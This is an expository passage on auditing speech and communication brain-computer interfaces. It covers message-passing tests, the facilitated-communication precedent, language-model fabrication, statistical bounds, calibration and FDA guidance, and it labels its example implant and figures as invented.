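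These calculations understate the evidence because they treat each answer as a coin flip. The method could also produce no answer, as it did for the sixth question. An unconscious patient would be unlikely to produce the tennis or house pattern on cue, let alone the right one five times. By contrast, the 2017 classifier always output "yes" or "no", even if the patient was asleep.

A short test can also miss someone who is communicating. Suppose a patient's decoded answers are right 70% of the time and the pass mark is 15 out of 20. Someone guessing would have a 2% chance of passing, but the patient would have only a 42% chance. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 59, someone guessing would have a 4% chance and the patient more than a 99% chance. But 100 questions could take weeks of sessions with someone who tires easily.

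An interface can convincingly pass a test with 70% accuracy and still get three answers in ten wrong. This is a serious problem if the question is whether to continue treatment. Repeating the question helps only if the errors vary from one attempt to the next. Asking it in opposite forms, such as "Are you in pain?" and "Are you comfortable?", helps reveal a bias towards "yes". Chaudhary and colleagues used paired statements of this kind in 2017.

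### Who is writing the message

Known-answer questions have a further weakness if someone helping the user also knows the answers. This happened with facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand, arm or shoulder of a person with autism, cerebral palsy or an intellectual disability while they point to letters. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* reports that the method attracted great interest because it seemed to reveal unexpected abilities. One court let a girl leave an institution to attend school after she apparently typed messages asking to do so. In the United States, some messages contained allegations of sexual abuse.

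In the early 1990s, researchers used message-passing tests to find out whether the user or the helper was writing. They gave the user information the helper didn't have, or showed each a picture the other couldn't see. If the user saw a cup and the helper saw a key, for example, the typed word would be "key". Users typically gave the right answer only when the helper knew it too. The helpers had been writing the messages, usually without realizing it.

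The method still has supporters. *Perspective*, a sympathetic account, says the support is meant to steady users' movements and encourage them, and that helpers should withdraw it as users improve. Some users may learn to type alone, but this wouldn't show who wrote the earlier messages. Ordinary questions about a user's family or past wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because helpers often knew the answers.

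### A language model as the helper

A generative language model can take the helper's place. The 2022 speller showed the man's mistakes, so anyone could see that his text was unintelligible on 63 days. A language model could have turned those failed attempts into fluent requests for a pillow or a massage, and he could not have objected. He did want more help from the software, though, and on day 183 he spelled "turn on word recognition".

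The brain signal would have supplied little of such a message. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate that his intelligible sessions conveyed an average of 5.2 bits a minute. If a model had written a full sentence from one minute of his selections, those selections could have distinguished among only about 37 equally likely sentences (2^5.2).

Birbaumer and Chaudhary had already worked on an interface that relies heavily on guessing. Tonin, Birbaumer and Chaudhary (2018), in *A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems*, proposed having a neural network work out a patient's statement from yes-or-no answers, as in the game of twenty questions. They designed it for answers that are only about 70% accurate. Each such answer conveys at most

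1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12 bits

Twenty such answers convey about 2.4 bits, enough to choose among five equally likely statements. Any further detail would have to come from the network's prior probabilities or from more questions.

Known-answer questions would have to change for a system with a language model. The model could name the capital of France on its own, and its prompt may include the patient's biography or recent conversations. A right answer is evidence of communication only if neither the model nor the people operating the system could have supplied it.

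A message-passing test could check whether the interface conveys what the patient means. Software picks one of 16 words at random and plays it to the patient through headphones, so nobody else in the room knows the word. The patient then tries to communicate it, and someone who doesn't know it writes down what the output seems to mean. If the words are equally likely, the chance of guessing three in a row correctly is 1 in 4,096.

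In some trials, the model's prompt should point to the wrong answer. For example, the patient might hear "harbour" while the prompt contains a family conversation about the mountains. If the system writes that he wants to go to the mountains, the answer came from the model, just as it came from the helper when the user saw a cup and typed "key". If it writes "harbour", the word must have come from the patient. A failure is harder to interpret, because he may have been asleep, misheard the word or forgotten it. Operators could check his tone control just before and after each trial.

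### Testing before movement is lost

Researchers can also start testing an interface while the user is still able to confirm its output. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis*, a 2018 study, followed three people with late-stage ALS for 27 months as they used flickering lights to control an interface. Their median accuracy was 83.3%. One became completely locked in but could still operate the system and answer yes-or-no questions. Because the researchers knew how well the system had worked for that person before, this result is more persuasive than one from someone who already couldn't respond when testing began, though it comes from only one patient.

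*Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* (2025) concerns how to tell whether a patient is conscious. A reliable measure of consciousness would help researchers tell a sleeping user from a faulty decoder, but it couldn't confirm a particular answer. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a completely locked-in person a generative language model and run a message-passing test.

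*Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (March 2026) describes a woman in the Netherlands who received an implant in 2015, when she could still communicate with her eyes. She makes a click by attempting to tap her fingers. If she keeps this up for more than 7.6 seconds, a window opens that lets her call a carer. The carer can then at least check whether something is wrong, which is a better safeguard than having a language model guess what she wants.

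## What a full audit of an interface would contain

A full audit would combine checks like the earlier ones, which each tested one weakness, and repeat them for as long as someone uses the interface. Noise tests showed that EEG-to-text models did as well without a brain signal. Synthetic signals showed that MEG word decoders relied on word timing. Removing categories of photographs from training showed how heavily some image decoders depended on those categories.

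Suppose a company offers an implant for imagined speech. The user thinks a keyword to switch it on and then imagines a sentence. A neural network turns the recording into phonemes, and a language model that also receives the recent conversation writes the sentence on a screen. The user can't speak but can still type slowly with an eye tracker. (The implant and its results are invented.)

### The claim and the inputs

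The company advertises that its implant turns thoughts into words with 95% accuracy. Nobody could test that claim, because it doesn't specify which thoughts or what counts as accurate. A testable version has three parts: when this user imagines a new sentence at home, at least 95% of the words on the screen are right; fewer than 1% of sentences contain fabricated content; and nothing appears unless the user has thought the keyword.

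An independent auditor writes this down before collecting any data, along with the number of sentences, the scoring rules and the pass marks. This stops anyone from dropping bad sessions afterwards, which happened in the retracted study of locked-in patients.

The auditor then lists everything the system receives during the test. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, recommends something similar in *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021), which suggests flow charts showing each algorithm's inputs and their sources. Any of these inputs could help the invented implant produce the right sentence without decoding it:

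| Input | How it could give away the sentence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recent conversation | It makes some replies much more likely | Supply a conversation that points to a different reply |
| List of contacts | It narrows down the possible names | Use names that are on the list and names that aren't |
| Start and end of the imagined sentence | They reveal its length | Compare sentences of the same length |
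| Microphone | It may pick up a carer reading the prompt | Play the prompt through headphones |
| The prompt itself | The brain may respond to hearing it | Have the user hear one sentence and imagine another |

The last test is especially important for imagined speech. The user memorizes a few sentences beforehand. In some trials, a tone after the spoken prompt tells them to imagine one of those sentences instead of the prompt. If the screen shows the prompt, the system has decoded what the user heard, and it might fail when there is nothing to hear.

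### How much the brain signal adds

For the signal-blind control, the auditor shuffles the recordings among sentences of the same length from the same day and leaves the conversation and all the other inputs in place. Software can repeat this 999 times without any further effort from the user. The p-value, the probability of doing this well if the recordings were irrelevant, is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that scored at least as well) / (1 + 999)

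If no shuffle matches the real score, p is 0.001. That shows only that the signal contributed something, so the auditor also needs to measure how much. Suppose the word error rate is 5% with the right recordings, 90% with shuffled recordings, and 80% when the language model has the conversation but no recording. The fair baseline is 80%, because a misleading recording can make the output worse than no recording would.

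The baseline also depends on the conversation. After "Would you like tea or coffee?", a language model would often guess the reply correctly without a brain signal, so the auditor should report results for predictable and unpredictable replies separately.

### Decoder output beside the final output

The auditor next compares the final words with those the decoder would have chosen from the signal alone. These are invented results for 1,000 words:

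| | Final word right | Final word wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone right | 690 | 10 |
| Decoder alone wrong | 260 | 40 |

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, call the 260 words that the language model corrected "repairs", the 10 it made wrong "regressions", and the 40 it left wrong "residual errors". The model raised accuracy from 70% to 95%, but a company that publishes only the 95% figure conceals that the model also replaced 10 words the decoder had right.

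To find out which of the 50 errors are fabricated, the auditor sets the language model's weight, λ, to zero and compares how well the recording fits the correct word and the word on the screen. If the correct word fits better, as with "wren" and "rain", the prior caused the error, and it counts as fabricated. If the wrong word fits better, noise caused the error. If the two scores are nearly equal, the auditor should record the cause as unknown. Words added without any matching signal also count as fabricated.

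Users could benefit from the same comparison. The screen might show "we did not hear the rain today" with "wren?" in small type below "rain". This is easier to read than a string of phonemes, and the user would only have to look at words the language model had changed. But with 260 useful repairs for every 10 regressions, most of these alternatives would be wrong, and the user might soon stop reading them. It would help to show an alternative only when the signal strongly favoured it.

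In a practice session, with the user's consent, the auditor could test whether the display works by replacing some correct words with plausible wrong ones and counting how many the user catches with and without the second line.

### Names, negations and improbable sentences

A test made up only of ordinary sentences makes the language model look more accurate than it is, because it will often guess them correctly. The auditor could instead use 300 sentences in five groups of 60: ordinary sentences, improbable ones, sentences with names, sentences whose meaning depends on a negation, and very short ones such as "not that one". Someone outside the company should write them and keep them secret.

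The negation group should contain pairs such as "please call the nurse" and "please do not call the nurse". In half the trials, the conversation should favour the sentence the user doesn't intend. The main score should be whether the output keeps the user's meaning, which the word error rate doesn't measure.

The auditor should publish a result for each group, with the number of sentences, and not just the overall average.

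### What 300 sentences can establish

Suppose the auditor finds no fabricated content in any of the 300 sentences. The true rate may still be above zero. If each sentence independently has a probability p of containing fabricated content, the chance of finding none in n sentences is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 with no fabrications, the bound is 0.99%, which is approximately 3/n. One fabrication raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%, so the company's claim of less than 1% would pass only if the test found none.

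The bound is weaker for each group of 60. Finding no fabrications among 60 names, for example, would still be compatible with a fabrication rate as high as 4.9%. Supporting the overall claim for names alone would take 300 sentences with names.

The calculation also assumes that the sentences are independent, but errors tend to come together on days when the signal is poor or the user is tired. Statisticians allow for this by using a smaller effective number of sentences:

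effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of sentences per session and r is the correlation between results in the same session. With ten sessions of 30 sentences and r = 0.1, the 300 sentences provide only as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 3.8%. If there are no errors, the auditor can't estimate r from the results and has to choose a value in advance. Testing a few sentences on each of many days would reduce the effect of this correlation.

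Even a 1% fabrication rate may be too high for some uses. Harrell's 183,060 rated sentences over 19 months average roughly 300 a day, so a 1% rate would mean about three sentences with fabricated content every day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sentences without a fabrication.

### Rest, sleep and private thoughts

The third part of the claim concerns output when the user isn't trying to communicate. The auditor leaves the system running while the user sleeps, rests, listens to the radio, reads, and silently rehearses a reply. Any sentence the system produces is an error, however sensible it looks.

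If no false sentence appears in T hours, the 95% upper bound on the average rate is about 3/T per hour. An eight-hour night with no false sentences is therefore compatible with an average of three a night. Lowering the bound to one a day takes 72 hours without a false sentence. The auditor should publish separate figures for sleep and private speech, because a good result over a long night of sleep could otherwise hide a poor one during reading.

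The test should also cover the period after the keyword. Someone might unlock the system, send a message and then go back to private thoughts. If the system doesn't lock again promptly, even a perfect keyword detector won't protect them.

### Repeating the tests at home

The FDA recommends following participants for at least a year and studying implants in the home, because laboratory conditions may not reflect the risks and benefits of real use. For this user, ten new prompted sentences a week would take a few minutes. Neither the carer nor the company's engineers should know the sentences, and the recordings shouldn't enter the decoder's training data.

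Suppose a software fault raises the share of sentences with fabricated content to 5%. An auditor who tests ten sentences a week would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such sentence within six weeks. That is slow, but the problem could last much longer if the only sign were a user's vague sense that the implant was working less well than usual. After any unexpected fabrication, the auditor could run a longer test the same week.

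Once a month, the user could also type a few messages of their own, hidden from the system, and then imagine them. Like the typed check suggested for Harrell, this would cover freely chosen sentences.

### Testing each update

When the company changes a model, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same stored test recordings. Suppose the new version corrects 15 sentences that the old one got wrong but gets 5 wrong that the old one got right. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The new version is probably better on average, but if all 5 of the sentences it newly gets wrong contain a negation, the company should fix that problem before releasing the new version.

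Old recordings can't show how the user will react to the new version, so a short live test is still necessary. Another option is shadow deployment, which Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists among the approaches FDA has discussed. The new model would run in the background at home while the user still saw the old model's output.

A decoder that adjusts itself every day can't have a full audit each time. An automatic run on the stored recordings could check each daily change, with live tests reserved for a new network, language model or prompt. The company also needs to know when its language model changes, because an update from an outside supplier could alter the output even if nobody has changed the implant's own software.

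### Calibration and withheld answers

A system can also attach a confidence to each sentence and withhold those it is unsure of. This is useful only if the confidence means something. A system is calibrated if sentences with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Here are invented results for 1,000 sentences, with a sentence counted as right only if every word is:

| Stated confidence | Sentences | Observed accuracy | Share shown if lower rows are withheld | Accuracy of those shown |
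|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 94% | 40% | 94.0% |
| 85% | 250 | 80% | 65% | 88.6% |
| 70% | 200 | 65% | 85% | 83.1% |
| 50% | 150 | 36% | 100% | 76.0% |

The system is overconfident, especially at the lowest confidence levels. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of sentences at each level, is 4.75 percentage points.

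The last two columns show how accuracy rises as coverage, the share of sentences the system shows, falls. Withholding the least certain 15% raises accuracy from 76% to 83%. Showing only the sentences in the top row raises it to 94%, but withholds 384 correct sentences, each of which the user would have to repeat or spell. The system would still show 24 wrong sentences with a confidence of 95%.

Here too, an average can hide a group of sentences with dangerously low accuracy. Suppose 40 of the 400 sentences in the top row contain a rare name, and 22 of those are right. If 98% of the other 360 were right, the accuracy for the whole row would still be 94%. Sentences with a rare name would have a stated confidence of 95% but be right only 55% of the time.

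Good calibration also doesn't show that a system's output depends on brain activity. A program that ignored the recording and always printed "thank you" with 3% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if users meant "thank you" 3% of the time.

If a language model states its confidence in words, the auditor shouldn't assume the number is accurate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for such statements. Fitting a correction on separate questions reduced the errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. A correction fitted on one person's ordinary sentences might not work for names or for another user, so the auditor should test it separately on each.

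In *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, Kim, Ko and Lee (2025) combined several networks, calibrated the confidence estimates and let the system withhold uncertain answers. Participants spoke aloud, so muscle activity may have contributed to the results, which may not carry over to imagined speech.

### When the language model makes errors look certain

Adding a prior changes a system's confidence as well as its answers. Zhang and Liu studied this with the MEG task described earlier, in which a decoder identifies the audio clip a person was hearing. A prior based on the earlier part of the sentence raised the decoder's accuracy from 44.4% to 58.8%. They measured confidence as the gap between the two highest combined scores.

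They then looked at the cases the decoder had first got wrong. When it had ranked the right clip second or third, the prior corrected 84% of the cases in the quarter with the widest gaps and 42% in the quarter with the narrowest. The pattern reversed when the right clip had started between 21st and 50th, with the prior correcting 0.55% of cases in the widest quarter and 1.37% in the narrowest. In almost half of the errors that remained, the right clip had started below 20th place.

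When the right answer starts far behind, most of the prior's effect goes toward closing the gap. Suppose the prior can shift the difference between two candidate clips by at most 5 points. If the right clip starts 4 points behind the leader, it can win by no more than 1. But if two wrong clips start tied at the top, the prior can push them 5 points apart. In one real case, the prior moved the right clip from 40th to 7th place, while a wrong clip's lead grew from 0.07 to 3.54.

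Recalibration can't solve this, because it changes the numbers attached to the scores but not their order. Zhang and Liu instead kept the decoder's and the prior's scores separate and trained a small network to estimate confidence from both. When the system could give only one answer, it answered 58.3% of the time, and 90.5% of those answers were right. A method based on the combined gap answered 48.7% of the time and was right in 89.1% of those cases. When the system could also give a short list of candidates, and about 92% of lists contained the right clip under either method, it answered 74.5% of the time with the separate scores and 56.7% with the combined gap.

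These gains are substantial, but the system still did poorly when the right clip had started out ranked between 21st and 50th. In those cases it produced a list 38.2% of the time, and only about half of those lists contained the right clip. The prior's scores were also much less informative when the prior was a language model, which is what most speech implants use. The experiment also used a fixed set of candidates, which a language model writing freely does not have.

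An audit of the imagined-speech implant should store both the signal score and the language model score for every test sentence. A final confidence of 87% for "rain" could mean that the signal favoured "rain" and the language model was neutral, or that the language model's score outweighed a signal favouring another word. The screen should distinguish these cases even if they are right equally often, because only in the first did the word come from the user's brain activity.

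### Error signals in the brain

The user's brain may provide another check. When people notice a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, EEG electrodes over the middle of the head often pick up a characteristic response within about half a second. Researchers call this an error-related potential, and some have used it to make a spelling device delete a wrong letter automatically. In principle, the same signal could flag a wrong sentence without the user pressing anything.

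Because most sentences are right, even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences are wrong and the user notices 40 of them. A detector that catches 80% of the noticed errors finds 32. If it also flags 10% of the 950 correct sentences, it raises 95 false alarms, and only about a quarter of its warnings are real. It would be more sensible to highlight flagged sentences and wait than to delete them all, which would remove about three good sentences for each bad one.

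The ten errors that the user didn't notice produce no error signal, and they are likely to include the most plausible fabrications. Surprise may cause a similar response, so the detector could also react to a correct but unusual word. An auditor could check for both problems by planting known errors and rare correct words in a prompted test. The implant's own electrodes, which sit in the motor cortex, might not pick up the response well, so the user might also need an EEG cap.

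When someone can't confirm a message in any other way, the absence of an error signal is weak evidence that the message was right, because the person may have missed the error or been asleep. An audit would still need known-answer questions and message-passing tests.

### What regulators and standards ask for

Several implants are moving towards the market. In November 2026, FDA cleared Neuralink's brain implant trial in ALS patients as a pivotal trial, the kind that provides the main evidence for approval (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Paradromics announced in October that FDA had allowed it to recruit people from across the United States for an early feasibility study of its speech implant. FDA has no separate approval route for brain-computer interfaces (Dhawan, 2026, *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology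 Needs Governance*).

Four FDA documents are relevant to an audit. The 2021 guidance on implants is the only one written for neural interfaces, and it isn't binding. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft about AI in medical devices generally. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on planning updates in advance. The newest, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is a discussion paper from August 2026 that sets no requirements.

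| Document | Output accuracy | Model updates | Generative components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant guidance (2021) | Developers choose a measure of success and justify it | Developers retest changed software and consider the risks of new algorithms | No mention in the recommendations on software or measures of success |
| Draft on AI devices (2025) | Validation of performance, with attention to data quality and bias | Management of changes throughout the product's life | FDA asked the public whether the draft was adequate for them |
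| Guidance on change plans (2025) | Depends on the tests in the plan | Updates listed in the plan don't each need a new application | No separate test for fabricated content |
| Discussion paper (2026) | Tests of the finished device, with pass marks set in advance | A request for ideas on handling changes to another company's model | The main subject, with hallucinations listed as a risk |

None of the four appears to call for a signal-blind control or for separate results before and after the language model. A developer could therefore follow all four and still report only the final accuracy on ordinary prompted sentences.

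The discussion paper could even encourage audits of the final output alone. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes its proposal to evaluate the final device that people use, and not just the underlying model. That is sensible for most products, because a model can behave differently once it is part of a device. But a speech implant's final output can't show on its own whether a sentence came from the user or the language model. FDA's 2021 guidance offers a starting point for fixing this. It recommends that developers who can't test the whole system explain how to trace a malfunction to the component that caused it. Applying that to every speech implant would require the decoder's output as well.

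FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For a speech implant, this would be a poor trade unless the monitoring included regular prompted tests, because crashes show up in complaints and usage logs but fluent fabrications do not.

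The evidence FDA accepts from the first speech implants may become the model for later ones, which makes these gaps more important. Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could take months or years, and notes that FDA accepted the first change plans in 2020, years before it published guidance on them. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

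The 2021 guidance also suggests that trial participants should be able to speak or type, and that developers should consider excluding anyone who depends on a ventilator, though developers can argue for different criteria. People who can type can provide ground truth, which makes the results more trustworthy. But these criteria would exclude people in a completely locked-in state, who could be harmed most by a fabrication because they can't correct it.

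UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not legally binding and focuses on principles such as consent, mental privacy and freedom of thought. Those principles support testing for unintended messages, but the recommendation doesn't specify how to test whether a decoder's output is faithful or how often to repeat the test after an update.

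No generally accepted reporting standard fills this gap yet. An IEEE working group, P2794, set out to write one for research on neural interfaces in living subjects. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds the safety evidence fragmented and proposes a small set of data that every study would collect. The proposal mainly concerns surgery, the condition of the device and the user's health. It would take only a few more lines to add the word error rate before and after the language model, the result of a matched control and the number of false outputs during rest.

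For older papers that lack such details, Yang and colleagues usefully treat a missing control as leaving the question open, since it doesn't show whether a system can decode.

### What an audit would cost the user

At 30 seconds a sentence, the main test of 300 sentences would take two and a half hours, and ten sentences a week would add a little over four hours a year. Software can run the shuffled controls and compare the old and new models on the same recordings, without taking more of the user's time. Although this is a modest burden for a company seeking approval, it may be a heavier one for a person with ALS. Short sessions would reduce fatigue, and the user should be free to stop. The auditor should still report unfinished sessions, since fatigue is part of normal use.

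Speech-language pathologists could run many of the home tests. According to *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, they already adapt conventional communication aids to each patient, which makes people less likely to abandon their devices. The pathologists would need to be trained in blinded testing and be independent of the company.

Logging the decoder's raw output during everyday use would make errors easier to investigate, but it would also preserve words the user chose not to send. The auditor can avoid most of this by keeping full recordings only for prompted sentences. During rest and private speech, the system could save the number of false outputs and delete the text. That would protect the user's thoughts, but the auditor would never know whether a false output was nonsense or an accurate record of something private.

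Checks also slow conversation. Harrell averages 56 words a minute at home, with sentences of about 11 words. If he spent three seconds checking every sentence, his speed would fall to about 44 words a minute. If he checked only the least certain 15%, it would stay at about 54. That is a strong reason to flag sentences selectively, but only if the audit has shown that the flags catch errors in names and negations. When consenting to treatment or making a will, the user could switch to checking every sentence.
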